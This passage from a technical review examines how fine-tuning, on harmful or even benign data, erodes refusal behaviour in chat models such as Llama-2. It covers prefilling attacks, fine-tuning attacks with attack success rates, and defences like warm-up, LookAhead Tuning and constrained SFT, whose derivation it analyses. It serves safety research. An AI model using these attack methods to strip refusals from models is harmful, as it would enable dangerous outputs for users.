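Some of the fall may have little to do with refusing. The ten strongest safety tokens include "cannot", but also "I", "can", "or" and a comma. A model that learns to answer with bare calculations or numbered steps will use fewer of these anyway. The measurements are also too far apart to show whether refusal words lost probability before safety fell. In the main experiments of the same paper, each pass covers 5,000 examples in batches of two, or 2,500 gradient steps if the software updates the weights after every batch. If the tracking experiment used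 similar settings, the first measurement came long after the equivalent of the first six steps on Llama-2.

### The opening does not account for everything

Qi and colleagues' prefilling test gives a rough idea of how much harm a changed opening can do by itself. For the untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ASR was 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Fine-tuning raised the ASR to 87.9%, whereas one would expect it to level off near 57% if fine-tuning changed only the opening.

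The comparison is inexact because the prefilled openings came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and the fine-tuned Llama may have learned openings that lead to harmful answers more reliably. But both tests used the same 330 requests and the same kind of judge, and the 30-point gap suggests that fine-tuning also made the model more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

A second result supports the same conclusion. Leong and colleagues took refusals that the aligned model had written, cut them off at various lengths and had the attacked models continue them. Even with up to 50 tokens of refusal in place, the attacked models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did with no prefix. If the attack had only removed the refusal prefix, putting it back should have restored most of the safety.

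Base models do better than this. Forcing base Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The two tests used different requests and different judges (Leong and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe), so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. But a model that has lost only its safety training should behave like the base model and finish the refusal. The attacked models had apparently learned to return to the harmful task even after starting to refuse. This change would barely show in the KL curve of Qi and colleagues, for the reason given above.

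The two attacks also differed in a way that is hard to explain by the first token alone. The "obedient agent" examples lowered the scores of refusal words by 3.9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the harmful examples. Leong and colleagues had chosen versions of the two models with similar harmfulness scores, so the smaller shift did not mean less harm. The "obedient agent" model was also more likely to abandon a refusal that it had been forced to start. A shift of 3.9 may be enough to remove the refusal prefix, so that any further shift makes no difference, but this would not explain why the "obedient agent" model abandoned forced refusals more often.

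Two attacks can produce a similar shift at the first token through different changes in the weights. Leong and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal state. In the aligned model it could, from about layer 14 of 32 to the end. After the model was trained on harmful examples, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply above layer 19. After training on the "obedient agent" examples, accuracy hardly changed, so the internal state still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this information no longer led to a refusal.

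### Does the early shift cause the loss of safety?

In these experiments, a large shift at the early positions accompanies the loss of safety but may not cause it. Fine-tuning might instead weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, which would show up first at the opening of the response because the model normally refuses there. Only an intervention can separate these possibilities. The most direct one is to restrict changes at the first positions during fine-tuning and see whether the model still refuses. Qi and colleagues designed constrained SFT partly as such a test.

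They also attacked the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained on recovery examples, in which a harmful opening turns into a refusal. If shallow alignment makes the attack easy, this version should resist it better. After training on the 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 55.2%, against 88.9% for the original model. With "obedient agent" data, it was 53.9% against 79.5%. Deeper alignment helped, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Part of the benefit may come from the extra safety training itself, because half of the time the recovery examples appeared without their harmful opening, as ordinary refusals.

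A third experiment used warm-up to limit the effect of the large gradients at the start of fine-tuning. The learning rate began very low and rose over the first ten steps. Warm-up alone gave no protection against the harmful examples, and the ASR ended at 89.4%. Large early gradients may explain why six steps are enough to cause damage, but smaller early updates don't prevent it if training continues for 25 passes.

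Wang and colleagues intervened on the model's word choices without training it. As it generated text, they either added 5 to the raw scores of 50 safety tokens or banned those tokens. They then did the same with 50 random tokens.

| Intervention | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the raw score | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Ban the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

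The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) on JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safety depends strongly on these tokens. However, they name the model in this test as Qwen2.5-7B, which is the base model elsewhere in the paper. The starting ASR of 33.5% fits that, since the aligned version scores 3% on the same test set. An experiment on a base model can show that promoting certain words is enough to make answers safe, much as a forced refusal prefix does, but not that an aligned model becomes unsafe because it loses those words.

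The random tokens are also a weak control. Adding 5 to a token's raw score multiplies its odds by about 150. That can change the whole answer when the token is "I" or a comma, but a random token usually starts out so improbable that it remains improbable. Boosting common words at every position could also produce broken text, which a judge would count as safe, so it would affect the ASR in the same way as a sensible refusal. Because the intervention acted on every position of the answer, it doesn't isolate the effect of the early ones.

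Banning the tokens is closer to what harmful fine-tuning does, but it raised the ASR by only eight points. That is a small effect for a mechanism that is supposed to account for most of the model's safety, although the ban was tested on a base model, which had little safety to lose. Testing the same ban on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have been more informative.

### Other models and other data

Several later papers report that fine-tuning changes the early positions most, although none repeats the 2024 measurement exactly. *DataShield* (2026) trained a model on harmless examples selected because they were likely to weaken safety, then measured its divergence from the aligned model on HEx-PHI. The largest shifts were at the first tokens. Training on examples selected as low-risk hardly changed the model. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model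 with a safe and an unsafe reference model across the training answers. The fine-tuned model moved most towards the unsafe one within the first few tokens, but it also moved considerably at some later ones, such as the seventh.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) reports a similar-looking curve for models fine-tuned on telecommunications data, with high divergence at the first few tokens and little afterwards. This is weaker support than it seems, because the divergence is from the unaligned base model. The early peak therefore shows where the fine-tuned models still differ from a model without safety training. Measuring what fine-tuning changed requires comparing them with the aligned model they started from.

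The peak need not be at the start in every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions of this model was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then faded. This suggests that the peak comes early in ordinary chat models because they decide with the first few words. But neither of these trained versions had undergone a fine-tuning attack, so the comparison doesn't show which positions an attack would change most.

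## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals too?

In a fine-tuning attack, the training answers contradict the model's refusals. Training on summaries of chat messages can also raise the attack success rate (ASR), even though the summaries don't contradict those refusals. A provider can't easily screen for this because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples pass through filters that look for toxic content.

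Qi and colleagues examined the problem in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on two ordinary tasks, summarizing messenger conversations (Samsum) and writing database queries (SQL Create Context).

| Gradient steps | ASR, Samsum | ASR, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 13.6% |
| More than 600 | 25.5% | 14.9% |

At 64 examples per batch, ten steps cover 640 examples, or about 4% of Samsum's training set. By step ten, the attack success rate had made 86% of its eventual rise on Samsum and 90% on SQL.

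### The missing "Sure, I'd be happy to help!"

On both datasets the gradient norm was much larger at the first few positions than later, as it was with harmful data, but for a different reason. Chat training makes the model assign very high probability to opening an answer to a harmless request with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The answers in the task data start directly with the summary or the query, so the model assigns their first tokens low probability.

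Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model, asked to summarise a chat, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.02 and "Amanda", the first word of the training summary, 0.001. The loss at position 1 is 6.9. The gradient with respect to the raw scores is 0.90 for "Sure", 0.02 for "I" and −0.999 for "Amanda". Training therefore lowers the score of "Sure", raises the score of "Amanda", and barely changes the score of "I", the word that usually begins a refusal.

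Harmless training data can damage refusals only through the weights that all requests share. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large early updates overgeneralize and disrupt the refusal prefix along with the pleasantry. In this picture, the model learns to drop its stock opening, which on a harmful request is "I cannot". They measured gradients on the task answers and the attack success rate on harmful requests, but not the intermediate step of how the probabilities of refusal words changed.

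### A gentler start

If abrupt early updates cause the damage, making those updates smaller should prevent it. Qi and colleagues tested this using the same ten-step linear warm-up that had failed to protect against the harmful examples. They applied it with the ordinary loss and with constrained SFT, their objective that limits how much the model's probabilities for the first tokens can change. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after full training. Its figures for the ordinary loss differ slightly from those in the appendix.

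| Training | Samsum | SQL | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Standard SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Constrained SFT | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Constrained SFT with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

On Samsum, warm-up provides nearly all the protection. The constraint alone provides almost none, perhaps because it takes effect only once the model has started to change, so it doesn't limit the very first updates. On SQL, either measure is enough. Warm-up also didn't reduce task performance. The model's ROUGE-1 score on Samsum, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was 51.9 with warm-up and 51.7 without.

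Warm-up has a large effect for such a small change. If step $k$ uses $k/10$ of the full learning rate, the first ten steps add up to 5.5 steps at the full rate, so warm-up removes 4.5 steps' worth of training from a run of more than 600.

The warm-up result also counts against the simpler explanation that learning to answer directly is enough to displace the refusals. The model trained with warm-up still refused harmful requests, even though it summarised just as well and so had presumably also learned to start with the summary.

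But warm-up shrinks the early updates at every position, so these runs can't show that the first tokens are the cause. The team's phrase "excessively larger gradient steps" can also mislead. They trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step the estimate comes from that same gradient, so nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate, whatever its gradient's size. Large gradients at the first tokens can therefore determine the direction of the early updates but have much less influence on the size of those updates. AdamW's estimates are also noisy in the first few steps, and warm-up limits the harm from that noise whatever the training data contains.

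Surprising training data alone isn't enough to cause the damage. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the version of Llama-2 that they had trained on recovery examples. With the ordinary loss and no warm-up, its ASR was 2.1% after Samsum and 3.8% after SQL. The recovery training had included harmless requests with the original model's own answers, so the new model probably still opened with a pleasantry, which would make the task data just as surprising. Its refusals still survived, perhaps because they depend less on the opening, or because the ordinary refusals in the same training set made the opening itself more robust.

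### Why the effect varies so much

GSM8K answers also start directly with the working, yet fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training on mathematics does less damage than training on summaries.

Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's ASR barely rose on any of the three tasks, going from 1.8% to 2.0% after Samsum, 2.8% after SQL and 2.9% after GSM8K. The SQL result is consistent with the hypothesis. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma already scored 88.0 on the task, against 14.9 for Llama-2, so it was probably answering with little more than the query and had no pleasantry to unlearn. The Samsum result fits less well, because Gemma's task score rose from 36.0 to 51.5 with almost no loss of safety.

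The team also trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama-2. At that rate, 100 harmful examples still pushed the ASR to 81.6%, but the rate may have been too low for ordinary training to weaken the refusals. Other experiments also suggest that the learning rate matters. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches than the official settings generally made benign fine-tuning more damaging. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises to a plateau at rates above $5\times10^{-5}$, and suggests a lower rate as a simple mitigation.

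Training on one ordinary task did not noticeably weaken refusals in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues trained it to sort AGNEWS articles by topic, with no harmful examples in the data, and its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 90.9%. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on three test sets. It fell from 1.60% to 1.28% on StrongREJECT, a difference of one answer out of 313, and from 3.0% to 2.5% on JailbreakBench, but rose from 7.0% to 8.0% on HarmBench.

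Ordinary training did no damage here, so the defences had none to prevent. Constrained SFT ended at 2.24% on StrongREJECT, slightly worse than no defence. PACT, Wang and colleagues' own method, keeps the probabilities of safety tokens close to those of the aligned model. It ended at 0.96%. They take this as a sign that PACT reduces risks that fine-tuning creates even without harmful data, but PACT improved on the untouched model by only two answers, and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

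It isn't clear whether the model, the task or the training method accounts for the better result. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, whereas the Llama-2 experiments had no such restriction.

Comparisons like these are difficult across the field. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run such an experiment only once, with one fixed set of parameters, because of the cost. They also disagree on whether longer training makes a model more harmful. The 2023 study found slightly less harmfulness after five passes through the data than after one, while another team found that harmfulness generally rose with more training.

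### Telling the model how its answer will begin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) test the idea more directly in *LookAhead Tuning* by changing the training data but not the loss. If the model gives the opening of a training answer low probability, they add that opening to the request.

One GSM8K problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The training answer starts "In one hour, there are 3 sets of 20 minutes." In the "real" version of the method, Liu and colleagues add "The answer begins with: In one hour, there are" to the question and leave the answer unchanged. The model can copy those six tokens from the question, so they produce little loss, and training on them changes the weights little.

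This gives away part of the answer, which may leave the model with less to learn. The "virtual" version avoids that by adding "The answer begins with: Let's solve this problem." to the question and putting "Let's solve this problem." before the answer. After training, the model gets requests with nothing added.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as Qi and colleagues. They report the share of safe answers to HEx-PHI requests, which is converted to ASR in the table. The middle column shows results for a prefilling attack with three harmful tokens.

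| Training on Samsum | ASR | ASR with prefilling | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 9.7% | 25.1 |
| Standard SFT | 30.9% | 69.4% | 52.7 |
| Self-distillation | 7.3% | 47.3% | 30.9 |
| Constrained SFT | 30.3% | 63.9% | 50.1 |
| LookAhead, real | 5.2% | 50.6% | 51.1 |
| LookAhead, virtual | 3.3% | 43.3% | 51.7 |

The virtual version kept most of the model's safety and nearly all of its improvement at summarising. In self-distillation, the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words, which makes them less surprising throughout. Self-distillation also reduced the attack success rate (ASR), but the model learned much less of the task.

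Constrained SFT did barely better than the ordinary loss, as it had on Samsum in the 2024 experiments without warm-up. Liu and colleagues mention no warm-up in their training settings, so this result may reflect a missing warm-up more than a weakness of the constraint. They also didn't compare LookAhead with warm-up alone, which had an ASR of 3.8% and a ROUGE-1 score of 51.9 in the 2024 runs. That is about as good as the virtual version on both measures, and it requires no change to the data.

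LookAhead provides evidence about the first tokens, which warm-up can't. On harmful requests, the LookAhead models diverged less from the original model over the first four tokens than models trained with the other methods did. At tokens 5 to 8, they diverged about as much as the others. Making the openings of harmless answers less surprising apparently protected the openings of answers to harmful requests, as the hypothesis predicts.

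Alternatively, "The answer begins with:" may make the training requests look different from the test requests, so that the new habits stay tied to that phrase. The models scored well on summarisation without the phrase, which counts against a strong version of this explanation. A control with an added phrase that revealed nothing about the answer would have helped to test it. Liu and colleagues did try other sentences, and even "dadjalsasdfghkjzmnb", which worked only slightly worse. The wording therefore matters little, but the nonsense string still introduced the answer's opening, so it was not such a control.

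The results in the prefilling column are more worrying. The virtual version's ordinary ASR stayed low, but when an answer already began with three harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully 43.3% of the time, up from 9.7% before training. The pattern is even clearer with GSM8K. Ordinary training on it gave an ASR of only 3.3%, but prefilling raised the rate to 53.0%. The virtual version reduced the prefilled rate to 37.6%. Changes in how the model begins its answers can't explain these increases, because the attack fixes the opening. The harmless data had also weakened whatever made the original model return to a refusal after a few harmful words, and a developer who ran only the standard safety test would miss this.

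Previewing more of the real answer made the models safer but tended to lower their accuracy on GSM8K. Both versions added less than 3% to the training time. Liu and colleagues tested only Llama-2, so it is unclear how much the method would help a model like Gemma, which lost little safety even without it.

### Has the refusal gone, or has something else outweighed it?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakened refusals by what happens inside the network. The researchers gave models safety training that brought the attack success rate (ASR) near zero, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The ASR rose to as much as 85.7%, far higher than Llama-2's after fine-tuning on the full Samsum dataset.

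Researchers converted the model's internal state at the first position of the answer into scores for vocabulary items after each layer. At each layer, they took the highest score on a fixed list of refusal words and subtracted the highest score on a fixed list of compliance words. In the aligned model, this margin, averaged over harmful requests, became positive near the output, meaning that refusal words scored higher. After training on 100 examples from Alpaca, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. Copying internal states between the two models showed that the final layer had the most influence on whether refusal or compliance words scored higher.

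The refusal words kept much of their score, which differs somewhat from the idea that fine-tuning lowers a refusal prefix's score as a side effect. But probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a refusal becomes just as unlikely whether its own score falls or a competing word's score rises.

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They support this with a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each part $b$ of the network:

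$$\widehat F_b = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_b^{(i)}\, {g_b^{(i)}}^{\top}$$

Each $g_b^{(i)}$ is the gradient of the log probability of a refusal with respect to the weights in part $b$, and the largest eigenvalue of $\widehat F_b$ measures sensitivity in the direction of weight change that affects refusals most. Safety training had reduced this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in a late part of the final layer. The corresponding value for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold there.

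Part of this increase follows from the definition, because the gradient is small when the model gives a refusal high probability and large when it doesn't. In the three-word example from the first section, the probability of "I" falls from 0.98 to 0.20, and the squared length of its score gradient rises from 0.0006 to 0.98. The measure would therefore rise after almost any training that made refusals less likely. It also shows where the increase occurred, which was in the last layers, while the measure continued to fall in the middle layers.

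Adding a fixed refusal-style prefix halved the attack success rate (ASR) without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the model still represents what it needs to refuse. Some attacks still succeeded, which suggests, like the prefilling results on Samsum and GSM8K, that fine-tuning changed more than the opening of the response.

Guo and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that a few unusual examples cause the damage. They compared random examples with those whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety, and all three selections did comparable damage. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) had earlier shown that a selected set of harmless examples could raise GPT-3.5's ASR from under 20% to over 70%, more than an openly harmful set of the same size. But the model Guo and colleagues used was so fragile that random data may already have done too much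 harm for selection to add much.

They found that LoRA and an optimizer designed to find weights less sensitive to small changes both reduced the early loss. This protection weakened with more training data, which they attribute to accumulated drift. On Llama-2, by contrast, warm-up alone had kept the ASR low through more than 600 steps. So the first few steps probably don't cause all the damage in every model.

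### Reasoning models that always start with "Okay"

Ordinary training can also teach a model to begin its responses with other words in place of the refusal prefix. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. These models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even on harmful requests that they eventually refused.

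The researchers tracked how strongly each model's internal state pointed in directions associated with refusal, and compared each reasoning model with a chat model from the same family. The two models' refusal signals partly matched while they processed a harmful request, but the reasoning model's signal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Forcing that token to be "Safety" cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

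This supports the idea that training for ordinary usefulness can weaken safety by changing how answers begin. But Samsum removes an affirmative opening, while reasoning data adds one, so the mechanisms differ. Yang and colleagues also compared related models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, and in the 8-billion model the signal dropped on harmless requests too. Not every reasoning model loses this much safety, since Qwen3-8B scored 5.8% on the same test without any intervention.

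## How does the constrained objective protect the first tokens?

Qi and colleagues reasoned that if refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, fine-tuning that barely changes the probabilities of those tokens should leave the refusals intact. Constrained SFT still trains on the customer's answers, but its loss function reduces each token's influence on training as the token's probability rises above its value in the aligned model. The influence fades quickly at the first five positions and only slightly at later ones.

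### The formula

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{\log\sigma(\beta_t\log r_t)}{\beta_t}\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$x$, $y$, $y_t$, $y_{<t}$ and $D$ mean the same as in the ordinary loss, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the same model before fine-tuning, and its weights stay fixed. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a positive number $\beta_t$ in advance for each position, which controls how tightly the loss restrains that position.

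The design borrows from DPO, which also puts the log ratio of two models' probabilities inside a sigmoid. DPO applies one sigmoid to each pair of preferred and rejected answers. Constrained SFT has no rejected answers and applies a separate sigmoid to each token, so the strength of the constraint can vary by position.

The formula is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

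This is zero before training, negative once the training token has become more probable, and positive if it has become less probable. The softplus function $S(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ is a smooth version of $\max\{z, 0\}$. Since $-\log\sigma(-z) = S(z)$, the loss at one position is

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,S(\beta_t\Delta_t)$$

### A very small beta and a very large one

Near zero, the softplus function is almost a straight line, $S(z) \approx \log 2 + z/2$. For a small $\beta_t$, the loss at one position is therefore approximately

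$$\frac{2\log 2}{\beta_t} + \Delta_t = \frac{2\log 2}{\beta_t} + \log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training can't change the first two terms, which leaves the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The error in this approximation is at most $\tfrac12\beta_t\Delta_t^2$, so it is good for tokens that have moved little and gets worse the further they move.

For a large $\beta_t$, the loss approaches $2\max\{\Delta_t, 0\}$. This is zero when the training token is at least as probable as in the aligned model, and it grows as the token's probability falls below that level. Qi and colleagues describe this limit as matching the aligned model's distribution, and they support this with a theorem. If every token in the vocabulary can occur in the data after every context, a loss of zero means that no token is less probable than in the aligned model. Since both sets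 of probabilities add up to 1, no token can be more probable either, so the two distributions must be equal.

Real fine-tuning data doesn't meet that condition, because a dataset usually has one answer per request and the loss therefore covers only one token at each position. In the invented three-word example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of "I", "Sure" and "Step" from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If the training answer begins with "Sure", the limiting loss is zero before and after, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 2.66. With $\beta = 2$, the loss even falls, from 0.69 to 0.0004. The large-beta loss penalises only a drop in the training token's probability. When that probability rises, a shrinking gradient limits the change.

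### The weight on each token

The derivative of the softplus function is the sigmoid, so the gradient of the loss at one position is

$$-\,2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In standard SFT the gradient is the same without the factor in front. Constrained SFT therefore multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t) = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

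where $r_t$ is the factor by which the token's probability has grown. Suppose the aligned model gave a token probability 0.001 and training has raised it to 0.1. Then $r_t = 100$, and with $\beta_t = 2$ the weight is $2/(1+100^2)$, or about 0.0002. The table follows the same token as its probability rises. In standard SFT the weight would be 1 in every row.

| Current probability | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
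|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.000002 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The weight depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the constraint mainly affects tokens to which the aligned model gave low probability. A token that started at 0.9 can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, so even with $\beta = 2$ its weight never drops below 0.89. This helps protect against harmful fine-tuning because an aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer low probability. But the formula doesn't take into account whether a token is harmful. If a training summary begins with "Amanda" and the aligned model gave that word a probability of 0.001, the constraint slows the learning of "Amanda" as much as it would slow the first word of a bomb recipe with the same starting probability.

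The weight can also exceed 1. If a training token's probability has halved, its weight at $\beta = 2$ is 1.6, so training raises that probability more strongly than the ordinary loss would. This helps only tokens that occur in the training answers. If no answer in an attacker's dataset begins with "I" and that word loses probability at the first position, the loss has no term that restores it.

The weight also never becomes negative. However much the probability of a harmful opening has risen, the gradient still increases it, but more weakly. A penalty on the KL divergence between the two models would instead grow with the distance between them and push the model back. Constrained SFT slows a change but doesn't reverse it, which matters for the first few steps of training.

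### The settings

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 at position 1, to 2 at positions 2 to 5, and to 0.1 from position 6 onwards. Limiting how far a model may drift during fine-tuning was already common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty, for instance, and other methods limit changes in the model's internal features. The constrained objective was new in making the limit much stronger at some positions than at others.

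The first position has a looser setting than the next four, although the loss and the gradient are largest there. This was deliberate, since the example commands in Qi and colleagues' code set a separate factor for the first token. They multiply a base value of 0.1 by 5 for that token and by 20 for the next four. The paper doesn't give a reason for the difference.

Suppose plain gradient descent could adjust the raw scores at a single position directly, with no other positions involved. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 would then take about 2.5 times as much training at $\beta = 0.5$ as with the ordinary loss, about 600 times as much at $\beta = 2$, and only 14% more at $\beta = 0.1$. On its own, the first position's setting would only delay a determined attacker.

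In the earlier ten-token example, the aligned model gave the first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.9. The tight setting at positions 2 to 5 would hardly matter, because tokens that start at 0.9 keep nearly their full weight. Almost all the restraint would come from the looser setting at position 1. The tight setting matters when the aligned model gives a low probability to a token at positions 2 to 5. In harmful answers that begin with "I can help with this", that token is "can" at position 2, and $\beta = 2$ cuts its weight to 0.02 once its probability has risen tenfold.

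The first position may be constrained less tightly because harmless tasks need the first word to change. A model learning to write database queries has to start with a new first word, after which the rest of the opening may be easy to predict. Constraining position 1 as tightly as position 2 could make such tasks hard to learn. Qi and colleagues tested one strong setting for all positions, which made the model worse at its tasks, but that test doesn't isolate the effect of the first position.

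The calculation above is only a rough guide to real training, for two reasons. First, all positions share the same weights, so the nearly unrestrained updates from position 6 onwards can also change the model's first-token probabilities, and the loss doesn't penalize such a change if it makes the training token more probable. Second, AdamW rescales the gradients, which can partly undo a reduction that affects all of them equally, so much of the constraint's effect probably comes from making the early positions count for less than the later ones in each update.

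### Why the first step is unconstrained

When training starts, the two models are identical. Every $\Delta_t$ is zero, so every weight is $2\sigma(0) = 1$, whatever the value of $\beta_t$. The gradient is the same as in standard SFT, and the constraint has no effect until the two models differ.

The factor $2/\beta_t$ in the loss produces this equality. Without it, the starting weight would be $\beta_t/2$, which is 1 at positions 2 to 5 but 0.05 from position 6 onwards. The later tokens, which carry most of the customer's task, would start with a twentieth of their ordinary gradient. In a footnote to the 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues say they added the factor to keep gradients comparable with those of standard SFT.

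An unconstrained first step is risky because fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. With the ordinary loss, two steps at the full learning rate raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 22.4%. The first of those steps would have been identical under constrained SFT. If that step raises the probability of a harmful opening far above its starting value, the weight then drops sharply, which slows further learning but does not undo the increase.

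Qi and colleagues added a ten-step warm-up for this reason. Its first two steps together amount to about 0.3 of a full step. The probabilities begin to move, the weights at the early positions fall, and the constraint is active before the learning rate reaches its full value. In their test with 100 harmful examples, the ASR after constrained SFT was 29.1% without warm-up and 4.6% with it, which fits this explanation.

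Warm-up also helped on Samsum with ordinary SFT, which has no constraint. Comparing runs with and without warm-up therefore doesn't show how much of its benefit comes from giving the constraint time to act.

### The derivation from reinforcement learning

Qi and colleagues derive the loss from reinforcement learning. The derivation explains where the log ratio comes from and why $\beta_t$ measures the strength of a constraint.

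The derivation of the constrained objective starts from a result by Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, is about steering a model's output without changing its weights. It treats each token as a decision, with a reward only when the answer is complete. The value $V(z)$ of choosing token $z$ next is the expected reward if the original model then finishes the answer. The new probabilities should favour tokens with high value without moving too far from the original model's.

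Qi and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning, with the aligned model as the original and a separate penalty strength $\beta_t$ at each position. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the new probabilities $\pi$, the quantity to maximise at position $t$ is

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,V(z) \;-\; \beta_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

All the distributions here depend on the request and the answer so far, which the notation leaves out. The solution, which is Theorem 2.1 of Mudgal and colleagues in slightly different notation, is

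$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)\,e^{V(z)/\beta_t}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the quantity above as $\beta_t\log Z - \beta_t D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. A large $\beta_t$ shrinks the exponent and keeps the solution close to the aligned model. Solving for the value gives

$$V(z) = \beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)} + \beta_t\log Z$$

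The fine-tuning data contains no rewards, so Qi and colleagues add an assumption. They treat each training token as preferable to what the aligned model would have written, and they model the probability of this preference as

$$P_t = \sigma\left(V(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{aligned}}}V(z)\right)$$

The derivation of the constrained objective adapts the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. In an attack, the assumed preference is the attacker's, and the derivation includes no separate reward for safety, so any protection has to come from the KL penalty.

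Substituting the expression for $V$ cancels $\log Z$ and leaves

$$P_t = \sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)} + \beta_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\Vert\,\pi^*\right)\right)$$

The next step removes the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and the sigmoid always increases, so dropping the term can only make the result smaller:

$$P_t \ge \sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

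To turn this into a training objective, Qi and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ in the log ratio with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ and treat the KL term as a constant. They take logarithms, divide by $\beta_t$ and sum over positions. The result is a lower bound on their original objective, and maximising it is the same as minimising the constrained SFT loss.

The published derivation has two small inconsistencies. Qi and colleagues write the value function in the solution as though the optimal model finished the answer, but in their own objective, and in the theorem of Mudgal and colleagues, the original model finishes it. They also reverse the two distributions in the final KL term. Neither inconsistency affects the resulting loss, because the algebra works with either value function and the bound requires only that the KL term be non-negative.

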